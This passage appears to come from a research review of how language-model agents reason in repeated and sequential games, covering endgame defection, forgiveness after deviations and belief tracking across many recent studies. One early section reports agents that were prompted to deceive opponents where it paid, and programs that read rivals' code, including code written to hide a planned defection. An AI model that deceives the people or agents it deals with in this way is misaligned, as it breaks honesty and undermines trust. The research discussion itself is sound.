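Language models can read code without constructing a formal proof, though they make mistakes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by showing models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when informative class names were removed, and 84% when all names in the code were scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

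These figures are not estimates of α, because estimating α would require knowing how often a model misses a planned defection, including in programs written to hide one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play ten-round games. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs between games after seeing the opponent's previous version. They did this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

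In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. After the first game, their programs read the opponent's code much less and relied more on the moves they saw. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other types. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become stable. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, the purely payoff-maximising type took over, so transparency does not make cooperation win in every game. The experiment gives little evidence about how much of the cooperation was due to transparency, since the agents always had access to each other's code.

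### If every deviation would have been foreseen

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, go further and suppose that players believe the others foresee whatever they do, and would also have foreseen any other choice. The analyst starts at the first vertex and eliminates outcomes that could not happen if the players foresaw them. An outcome is eliminated if a player on the way to it could turn off onto another branch where every remaining outcome is better for her. In the four-move centipede, the reasoning is as follows:

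1. Ann can get 1 by stopping at v1. If she foresaw that Bob would stop at v2 and leave her with 0, she would stop first, so he would never reach v2. This eliminates (0,3).
2. Every remaining outcome after v1 gives Ann at least 1, so she continues. Bob also continues at v2, since stopping there is no longer possible.
3. Ann can get 2 by stopping at v3. If she foresaw that Bob would stop at v4 and leave her with 1, she would stop first. This eliminates (1,4).
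4. Only (3,3) remains if Ann continues at v3, so she continues, and so does Bob at v4.

The method assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Ann gets 1 at two end points here, but breaking the tie either way leads to the same result.

The players also reach (3,3) in the efficient-ending game, because Ann's guaranteed 2 at v1 eliminates both (1,1) and (0,0). Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium of this kind always exists, and that no other outcome is better for both players. Their method makes no assumptions about what players would do at vertices that play does not reach, so it avoids the puzzle of how Bob should interpret a move he had ruled out.

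The method can, however, require a player to give up a higher payoff. At v4 in the centipede, Bob must accept 3 when he could take 4. In the game from Reny where the two rules for interpreting surprises give different results, Ann continues throughout and gets 4. Bob gets 0, although he could have taken 2 by stopping at v2. The justification is that if he had been going to stop there, Ann would have foreseen it and stopped at v1.

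### Can a choice affect a decision already made?

One objection is that Ann's choice cannot change what Bob has already decided. Once his decision is final, she does better by defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whether he cooperates or defects.

When players are translucent, Bob chooses after Ann's plan has leaked to him or his program has read her code. Her change of plan therefore causally affects his choice, so she cannot hold his move fixed when she compares her options. If she can replace her code after he has read it, the replacement does not affect his choice, and she should defect.

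Capraro and Halpern's model makes the same prediction for people who know what the other player has chosen, since detection can no longer change that choice. They cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which about 90% of people defected when they knew the other's choice and 63% when they did not. But the causal answer does not justify cooperation by anonymous players at computers, who cannot detect each other's plans. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where these beliefs are arguably inappropriate.

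Perfect prediction cannot rely on the causal answer either. Fourny and colleagues compare it to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. A second box visibly contains a thousand dollars. Some people take only the closed box because the predictor would have foreseen a different choice, while others take both because the million is either already there or not. Fourny and colleagues regard both groups as rational under different assumptions, but they build their equilibrium on the first group's reasoning. They state that a player's choice has no causal effect on the past.

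Readable code supports part of their conclusion. Suppose Ann reads Bob's program before the centipede game begins, and he cannot change it afterwards. If the program stops at v2, she stops at v1 and he gets 1. If it continues at v2 but stops at v4, she stops at v3 and he gets 2. If it always continues, so does she, and he gets 3. Bob's developer therefore has an ordinary causal reason to submit the program that always continues.

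That reason applies to the developer's choice of program, not to a choice that Bob makes during the game. The same is true if Ann runs a copy of Bob beforehand, because his developer can influence what the copy does but Bob cannot change it afterwards. By v4, Ann has already continued, so if Bob is still free to choose, stopping gives him 4 instead of 3. Ann would then get 1, when she could have taken 2 at v3.

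## Do language-model agents defect when they know the last round?

Language models differ widely in what they do when they know a game is about to end. Some cooperate until the last round and then defect, some cooperate through the last round, and some defect from the start. The reason is rarely clear from their choices alone. A model may cooperate near the end because it has not reasoned backward from the last round, because its training gave it a preference for cooperating, or because it doubts that the other agent will defect.

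### What a fair test needs

A selfish agent needs no belief about the other player to defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but defecting in each earlier round requires another level of belief about the other's reasoning. Defecting in the last round is therefore a much easier test to pass than defecting in every round.

In a fair test, researchers tell the agent how many rounds there are and make the payoffs clear enough for it to work out what each choice earns. To interpret the agent's choices, they also need to consider whether it is playing a copy of itself, another model or a fixed program, and what it was told about its opponent. For example, the best plan against a program that copies the agent's previous move is to cooperate until the last round, so cooperating in round 9 of 10 doesn't show poor reasoning.

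In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe their own test, in which the agents were never told the number of rounds. Seven language models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could exchange messages. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. They later checked the game records and found that the prompts gave the current round number but not the total. They withdrew the comparison because an agent that does not know when the game will end has no last round to reason back from, and can have good reason to cooperate with a partner who may retaliate.

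Their software had also recorded defections that no model chose. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded every empty answer as a defection, including 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. With the empty answers included, cooperation seemed to fall to 76%. Among the answers that models gave, it was 94.5% in the first two rounds and still 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

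The same fault could spoil a test in which the agents do know which round is last. If models reason for longer as the end approaches, they will return more empty answers then, and the records will falsely show a burst of last-round defection.

### Three endgame patterns in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers. The prompt told each model that it would play ten rounds with the same player and which round it was in. It also described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves and gave the options neutral labels such as J and F. The endgame analysis covers 7,668 ten-round games. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in percent.

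| Model | Developer | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
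| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three types of agent. "Terminal cooperators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate in more than half of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. "Strategic exploiters", such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round 9 but less than 10% of the time in round 10. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20% of the time in every round.

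The boundaries between the types are not sharp. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also almost completely stop cooperating in round 10, but they don't meet the definition of a strategic exploiter because they cooperate less than half the time in round 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates about half as often in round 10 as in round 9 and fits none of the three types.

The most striking figures, for the larger Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro, come from a small part of the data. These models were among the nine most capable, which played only fixed programs, once in each combination, and account for 675 of the 7,668 games. The other sixteen models, mostly smaller, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, five times in each combination. The programs included ones that always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or copy the previous move. The prompt called the opponent "another player",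 so a model could not know that it faced a program.

Claude Opus 4.6's final-round cooperation rate of 57% probably reflects how many of these programs were still cooperating late in the game. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. Its final-round rate with the programs that were still cooperating may therefore have been much higher than 57%. Its overall rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, so knowing that the game was about to end seems to have made little difference.

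Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the last round. Affonso compares its play to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates for most of the game because the other player may be committed to tit-for-tat. But to play this way, Gemini 3 Pro only needed to recognise that nobody can punish a defection in round 10. If it had also expected a selfish opponent to defect in round 10, it would have had a reason to defect in round 9, where it still cooperated 54% of the time. Cooperating in round 9 may not have been a mistake, since the best plan against several of the programs it met is to cooperate through round 9.

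Affonso suggests that the Claude models learned in training to value cooperation for its own sake, citing in part their written reasoning, which still mentions fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. But Affonso cautions that the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices, which the experiment cannot rule out. Affonso had planned to vary the goals in the prompts but did not do so on a large scale, so it is unclear whether the models would still cooperate in round 10 if told to earn as many points as possible.

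The figures also combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games, and in some of those a selfish player may have a reason to hold back. In one such game, players harvest from a shared stock, and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. A player who expects the others to take 40 does best by taking only 30, even in the last round.

The newest models in this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are no longer their developers' strongest, and their successors may not behave the same way. Cooperation has changed greatly between models from the same developer. Across all rounds, it fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

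### Smaller models and the known end

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the largest of six Qwen 2.5 models responded to a game having a known end but did not respond to the last round when it came. The models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All six belong to one family, so differences between them are more likely to come from size than from the developer's methods.

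Groups of four copies of a model played a ten-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every member, so an agent lost 0.6 points for each point contributed, whatever the others did. Backward induction therefore predicts that selfish agents contribute nothing in any round.

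Teo compared this game with one with no fixed end, where the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one. Cooperation can be rational in the open-ended game. If all four agents contribute everything, each gets 32 points per round. An agent that keeps its 20 points while the others contribute gets 44 in that round, but only 20 in each later round if the others then stop contributing. Contributing everything therefore yields at least as many expected points as keeping the 20 if the chance of another round is at least one half.

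The 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 points more in the open-ended game than in the game with a known end, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The smaller models contributed about the same in both games, as did models of any size without that training.

When the prompt said that the current round was the last, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every randomness setting but one, an exception Teo treats as noise. In the main experiment, which did not announce the final round this way, the instruction-trained version still contributed about 8 points in round 10, which reduced its own payoff by 4.8 points. Teo concludes that the model recalls how people or texts treat a type of game, such as one with a known end, and does not reason through the particular game it is playing.

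The result may depend on the answer format as well as on size, because the models had to reply immediately with only their contribution and could not write out the steps of reasoning backward from the last round. The last-round prompt printed in the paper's appendix also lists only two earlier rounds of a game that it describes as ten rounds long. A model that received it in that form had contradictory information about the game's length.

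Teo contrasts these results with Affonso's, where larger models defected in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear only above a certain size. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 fit this pattern, but the larger Claude models do not. Size may contribute to backward reasoning, but it does not determine whether a model defects in the last round.

### Do first defections move earlier with experience?

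People who play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas tend to start defecting earlier as they gain experience. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in societies of five agents, all based on the same model. Each agent played a ten-round match against every other agent, and then the cycle repeated. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and told the agents to maximise their total score. Agents saw anonymous records of earlier matches but could not recognise earlier partners.

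For each match, Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which an agent first defected, or 11 if it never did. If agents were learning to reason backward, this number should fall steadily from one cycle to the next. The five models, which had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, did not show this steady fall. Some agents switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, and some defected early for no apparent reason. An agent that defects once in round 2 and then cooperates until the end is recorded as a 2, even though its defection did not spread backward from the last round.

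The researchers also instructed two of the five agents in some societies to cooperate persistently and not to exploit the final rounds. With the three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, the agents without this instruction defected about 0.6 rounds later on average than in a society without persistent cooperators. With the two non-reasoning models, the first defection came about 1.4 rounds earlier. An agent that expects more cooperation from its partners has a reason to wait longer before defecting, so the reasoning models' delay is consistent with a change in what the agents expected. Most of the delay came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which defected 1.3 rounds later.

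In another experiment, Qwen3-8B played 30-round games against fixed programs, and its written reasoning shows how a model can defect without reasoning backward. The model reasoned that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how the opponent might respond later. It leads to defection in every round, as backward induction does, but doesn't use the end of the game. Constant defection by a model such as GPT-5 Nano is therefore weak evidence of backward reasoning.

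Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total score. In the mixed societies, Qwen3-8B cooperated more and defected later, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training, changed little. The payoffs and the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that at least some of Qwen3-8B's defection came from looking only one round ahead. However, the reminder also implies that cooperation is the better answer, and Qwen3-8B may have responded to that.

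### A centipede with two endings

A centipede game can separate beliefs from preferences better than a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the last mover's choice ends the game and she has nobody left to predict. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on two versions of a six-move centipede game. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass. A player who takes the money gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%. If nobody takes it, both players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

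Backward induction predicts that a selfish player takes the money at the first vertex in both versions. At v6, the second player can take 180, which is better than either nothing or an equal share. At v5, the first player can take 150, and she can't get more by passing. A selfish player should therefore take at v5 and v6, whatever she believes about the other player.

At the earlier vertices, a selfish player's best choice depends on how likely she thinks the other player is to pass. At v1 she can take 30. If she passes, she gets 20 when the other player takes at v2, and can take 90 at v3 when he passes. Passing at v1 has the higher expected payoff if she thinks the probability that he passes is above 1/7. The same calculation gives thresholds of 1/3 at v2, 5/11 at v3 and 7/13 at v4.

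GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split, even at the last two vertices, v5 and v6, where doubt about the other player could not justify passing. Its passes there suggest that it preferred an equal division. In the version where both could end up with nothing, it became much more likely to take the money in the second half of the game, so it evidently distinguished between the endings. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took the money from v3 onwards.

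GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took the money almost every time at most decision points, which is consistent with backward induction. Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the comprehension test from the original experiment with people. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B each succeeded less than 23% of the time. Because Nano and Qwen could not reliably answer basic questions about the game, they probably did not choose their moves by reasoning backward from its end.

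None of the models could reason before answering. Saponara and colleagues asked about each vertex separately and recorded the probability that the model's first token would be the label for taking. One version of the prompt asked the model to choose the action it preferred, and another asked it to predict what a human participant would choose. They report that behaviour varied more between models than between the prompts, so a model's pass may reflect what it expects human players to do as much as its own preference.

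They also gave the models profiles describing how much weight a person places on other people's outcomes. Models with a more generous profile were less likely to take the money at every vertex except v6 in the version where passing leaves both players with nothing, so even a generous player should take the money. The models can therefore turn a stated preference into suitable moves, but this does not show what they prefer by default. When Saponara and colleagues measured default preferences directly, the models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

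### Telling the explanations apart

A selfish agent might cooperate in round 9 because it has doubts about the other agent, but those doubts give it no reason to cooperate in round 10, the last round. It would have a reason if it thought the two agents' choices were linked, for example because it may be playing a copy of itself or an opponent that can detect its plan. Otherwise, the Claude models' cooperation in the final round must come from a failure to reason backward or from a preference for cooperating.

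A preference for cooperation would not contradict backward induction, because the points in the prompt may not measure everything the agent values. Suppose an agent values each of its opponent's points at a fraction w of one of its own. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent should cooperate if w is at least 2/3.

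But an agent that cared this much about its opponent's points would also cooperate with a defector, since 5w is then more than 1 + w. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, so concern for the opponent's points cannot explain its play by itself. A preference for returning cooperation would fit better. So would a simple habit of copying the opponent's previous move, which would fit equally well and involves no backward reasoning.

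Affonso's comparison of models with and without extended reasoning is a partial check. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. Extended reasoning improved both models' scores in games of strategic depth, which include the centipede. Better strategic reasoning thus reduced cooperation only slightly. However, these rates cover all ten rounds, so cooperation could still have changed in the last one.

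Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by changing one feature of the game at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Agent that fails to reason backward | Agent that prefers to cooperate | Selfish agent that doubts its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to work out the last-round payoffs before choosing | cooperates less in the last round | still cooperates in the last round | already defects in the last round |
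| Tell it exactly which program it faces | may still miss the most profitable plan | may cooperate for longer than is profitable | follows the most profitable plan |
| Tell it that nobody benefits from the opponent's points | does not change | cooperates less, if it was trying to help the opponent | does not change |

Experimenters who ask a model which action earns more should also tell it clearly what its goal is. If the model has been told to maximise its own points, correctly answers that defecting earns more, and still cooperates in the last round, it understood the choice. Levitt and colleagues used the "race to 100" game as a similar check on their chess players.

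Telling the agent which program its opponent runs also lets researchers count how many steps the agent reasons back. If the opponent cooperates until the agent defects, but defects in the last k of ten rounds regardless, the agent's best reply is to defect in the last k + 1. With k = 1, the agent earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 by defecting from round 9, but only 28 by starting in round 8 or waiting until round 10. A harder version would describe the opponent as making the best reply to this program, so the agent must first work out the opponent's plan. Each further layer adds one step of backward reasoning without making the opponent's behavior uncertain.

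For a model that defects from the start, the most useful change is to remove the known end, as Teo did. If the model defected because it reasoned backward from the last round, it should cooperate with a reciprocating opponent once the game is likely enough to continue. If it compares only the current round's payoffs, as Qwen3-8B did, it will keep defecting.

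## How do language-model agents respond to an observed deviation?

Language models often retaliate when another player defects unexpectedly. Few experiments have tested whether the defection also changes what the models expect that player to do next. An agent can retaliate and still be sure the other player is rational, so its moves alone do not show how it has revised its beliefs.

### GPT-4 and the player that defected once

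In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models. The most capable was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. One opponent was a fixed program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected for the rest of the game. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference.

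Defecting in every round from round 2 onward is the most profitable response, though it also looks like a grudge. The program cooperates in those rounds regardless of what GPT-4 does, so nine defections earn 90 points and nine rounds of cooperation earn only 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

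GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. According to an earlier version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it resumed in round 3. If it then cooperated to the end, it gave up 16 points, since the program would have cooperated anyway. GPT-4 may have treated the defection as an accident and predicted no more defections. But the added sentence also suggests that forgiveness is appropriate, and GPT-4 may simply have followed that suggestion.

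Akata and colleagues did ask for forecasts in another game, where two players score only if they choose the same option but each prefers a different one. The opponent alternated between the options. GPT-4 predicted this pattern correctly from round 5 but kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before choosing, it began to alternate too. A model can therefore forecast correctly and still choose an unsuitable move, and asking for the forecast first can change its choice.

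### Retaliation without doubt

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, backward induction leads players to defect. An unexpected defection is therefore poor evidence that the other player is irrational, although it may show that she is less cooperative than she seemed. Most experiments on forgiveness in language models test how the models respond when they expect cooperation and the other player defects, rather than how they respond to a departure from backward induction.

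*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) shows that retaliation need not come from doubts about an opponent's rationality. GPT played five rounds with an instruction to be either fair or selfish. The fair version almost always cooperated in round 1, but if its opponent defected while it cooperated, it cooperated in the next round only about 2% of the time. It was slightly less forgiving than the selfish version. A fair player has a reason to punish someone who exploits her, whether or not she thinks the other player is rational.

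Studies of newer models have also mostly recorded moves. Affonso had models play against fixed programs, one of which defects in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move, so every model that meets it faces the same early defection. *CoopEval* (2026) charts how often various models choose each action after each action by the other player in four games. Such charts describe a model's responses well, but they don't show what the model believed when it chose.

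*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Each agent picks a quantity, and the more one agent picks, the less the other can earn. In round 6 the experimenters made the opponent deviate by raising its quantity to 5.625, and the language-model agent responded with 5. In round 7 they had the opponent make a conciliatory move by lowering its quantity to 2.5, and the agent immediately returned to a cooperative 3.75.

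The study describes this as a loss and recovery of trust, but it infers the level of trust from the agent's own choices. It sets trust to zero after the betrayal and then calculates how strongly the agent must dislike unequal quantities to choose 5. With the study's payoffs, 5 is also what each selfish agent would choose in the equilibrium of a single round, so a simpler explanation is that the agent may have gone back to that quantity without wanting to punish anyone.

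### Beliefs in the written reasoning

Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured a model's belief about its opponent separately from its choice. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds against five kinds of fixed program. They showed it the last ten rounds of play and told it there was a good chance of another round, but not how long the game would last.

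After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Das and Dube asked it which kind of opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Its belief about the opponent generally settled before its choice. In the median case, the belief stopped changing after 29% of the reasoning against a program that always defects and after 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice settled after 98% of the reasoning.

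In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model's final identification of its opponent's strategy was wrong. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in the same reasoning. When its final identification was correct, it tended to cooperate. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and so it defected again.

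This mistake is hard to correct because the model's own defections produce evidence for it. A tit-for-tat player keeps defecting as long as the model does, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same as ten rounds against a program that always defects. Das and Dube point out that the model's low confidence in the true opponent is therefore not always a reasoning error. The model could still find out which kind of opponent it faces by cooperating.

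Suppose that ten rounds remain, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent can test its opponent by cooperating twice, then going back to defecting if the opponent still defects. This test loses 2 points against a program that always defects. Against tit-for-tat, the agent can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 29 points instead of the 10 it would get by defecting throughout. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of tit-for-tat is above 2/21, or about 10%. The model in the study had often considered tit-for-tat seriously before rejecting it, so by this calculation it gave up too early.

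The study covers one fairly small model, and larger models may reason better about ambiguous records. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly divides the problem into forming a belief, updating it and acting on it. It attributes poor play to failures to connect these steps.

### People adapt more than models do

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people who had played the same games. It reports what players chose after each outcome in rock-paper-scissors, where players gain nothing by cooperating, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. So its results concern how players adapt to an opponent, not whether they forgive a defection.

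Players played 50 rounds against each of two programs. After a win or a loss, each program followed its rule 80% of the time. The first program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. The table shows the average number of rounds won minus rounds lost.

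| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Language models | +4.5 | −6.4 |

People changed their habits when they faced the second program, but the models hardly did. After a loss, many of the models switched more than 60% of the time to the move that their previous move beats, whichever program they faced. That habit happened to work against the first program but not the second. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst against the second program, losing 20 more rounds than it won. These models are now well behind the leading ones, but the result shows that a model can react consistently to each outcome without learning much about its opponent.

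### When moves go wrong at random

Two tit-for-tat players, who each copy the other's last move, cannot recover if one defects by mistake. They take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake can leave them both defecting, for 1 point each per round. More forgiving players avoid this, but an opponent who recognises their generosity can exploit it.

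*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studied populations in which more successful types of agent spread. When the populations started with equal numbers of each type, noise made aggressive outcomes more common for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. With the same prompt, the share of cooperative outcomes fell by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini but changed by only one point for Claude 4.6. These figures describe where whole populations end up, so they do not show whether an agent treated a particular move as an accident.

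*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of past rounds that agents could see from 0 to 80 and reported that longer recall reduces cooperation, possibly because agents continue to see old defections for longer.

### What models expect of other models

An agent's response to a surprise also depends on what it believed beforehand. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, measured such beliefs with a guessing game. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and each further step of this reasoning lowers it. Players with common knowledge of rationality all guess 0.

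Kim asked 28 models to play against people, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you", 50 times each. Seven models, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or gave inconsistent results. For the other 21, the guesses were as follows:

| Opponents | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models "like you" | 0 | 3.7 |

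A guess of 20 makes sense if the average will be about 30, so these models expected people to reason only a step or two. They expected other AI models to reason much further, and models like themselves slightly further still. Kim calls this pattern self-awareness, but different expectations about different opponents are enough to produce it. Some models may also have recalled that 0 is the textbook answer for perfectly rational players.

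The game has one round, so the models never saw an opponent depart from what they expected. Still, the result suggests that two AI agents may start out with more confidence in each other's rationality than either would have in a person's. If so, an odd move would surprise them more coming from an AI than from a person. No one has tested whether they would then lose confidence or explain the move as a slip.

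### Agents that learn from what they observe

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies the long-run outcome of play if agents do learn from each other's moves. A "reasonably reasoning" agent initially assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, then updates them by Bayes' rule. Its plan need not be the best at first, but it must eventually come arbitrarily close to a best response to its beliefs. These requirements apply only to situations that play reaches.

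Kang argues that language models act more like samplers than like exact maximisers. A sampler draws one theory of its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that theory. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, its expected payoff is lower than an exact maximiser's by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. For an agent that gives one theory 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss disappears as the agent becomes sure of the right theory.

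The convergence result rests on several assumptions:

- **An endless game.** The agents play the same game forever, see every move and give less weight to later payoffs. The payoffs must not belong to a class in which learning and best responding can conflict, as they can in rock-paper-scissors.
- **A grain of truth.** No agent's initial beliefs give zero probability to anything that can actually happen.
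- **Identifiable strategies.** An agent that samples has a finite list of theories that includes the true one. Observed play eventually singles out that theory, or others that call for the same response.

The grain of truth ensures that the agents' forecasts become accurate along the path of play. Since each agent also responds almost optimally to its forecast, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. More precisely, for any margin ε, play eventually stays within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

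The theorem doesn't settle what happens in a game with a known end. It puts no limit on how long convergence takes, so a ten-round game may end before the agents have learned enough. In an endless prisoner's dilemma, patient players can be in equilibrium whether they cooperate or defect, and the theorem does not determine which. But with a known last round, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection throughout, so agents that converged would stop cooperating.

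The grain of truth also rules out moves to which the observer had assigned zero probability, which cause trouble in theories of belief revision. Under Ben-Porath's condition against such surprises, Ann stops at once in the centipede game.

In Kang's experiments, each theory on an agent's list predicts definite moves, and one wrong prediction is enough to eliminate it. An agent that applied this rule strictly would permanently reject the true theory if its opponent made one accidental move. An agent that allows for accidents can recover. Suppose it is 90% sure that it faces a cooperator, otherwise expects a defector, and thinks either would make the wrong move 5% of the time. After one defection, its confidence that it faces a cooperator falls to 32%. One cooperative move then brings it back to 90%.

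Kang tested the approach with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, which played at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. The prompt told the agents to expect cooperation, with three rounds of punishment after an exploitative defection. In rounds 190 to 200 of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that used the sampling procedure followed the cooperative path 99.5% of the time, while agents that chose directly, or after predicting only the next move, never followed it.

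Much of that success came from the procedure around the model. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a list, and the procedure then simulated the game to find the best reply. The prompt also supplied the optimistic belief needed for cooperation. Because the score counts only moves on the cooperative path, it is little evidence of how the agents would treat a deviation. Kang describes a control with a fixed number of rounds but gives no results for it in the main text.

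### How to measure tolerance

Under Taşdemir's theorem, if a game has fewer than 2n+3 moves, players who tolerate n errors can reach only the backward induction solution. Researchers could find a model's n using the efficient-ending game and its longer versions. The model would play Bob and make his last choice, just before Ann's final move.

The researchers tell the model that both players plan to stop at every vertex before the last, where Ann would continue, and that each knows the other's plan. A program then chooses to continue for both players until Bob's last choice. Before each of Ann's moves, the researchers tell the model that she still expects Bob to stop next, so her decision to continue counts as an error. They then ask the model how likely she is to continue at the last vertex.

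| Moves in the game | Ann's errors before Bob's last choice | Tolerance needed to guarantee cooperation | Bob should continue if his forecast is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1/5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1/7 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 1/13 |

As the last column shows, a model in the five-move game should still continue after its forecast has dropped from 100% to 25%, so its choice alone would not reveal this large loss of confidence. At the last vertex, continuing is better for both players, so a rational Ann would continue whether she is selfish or generous. A forecast that she will stop therefore reflects doubt about her rationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, the forecast would also depend on the model's guesses about her preferences.

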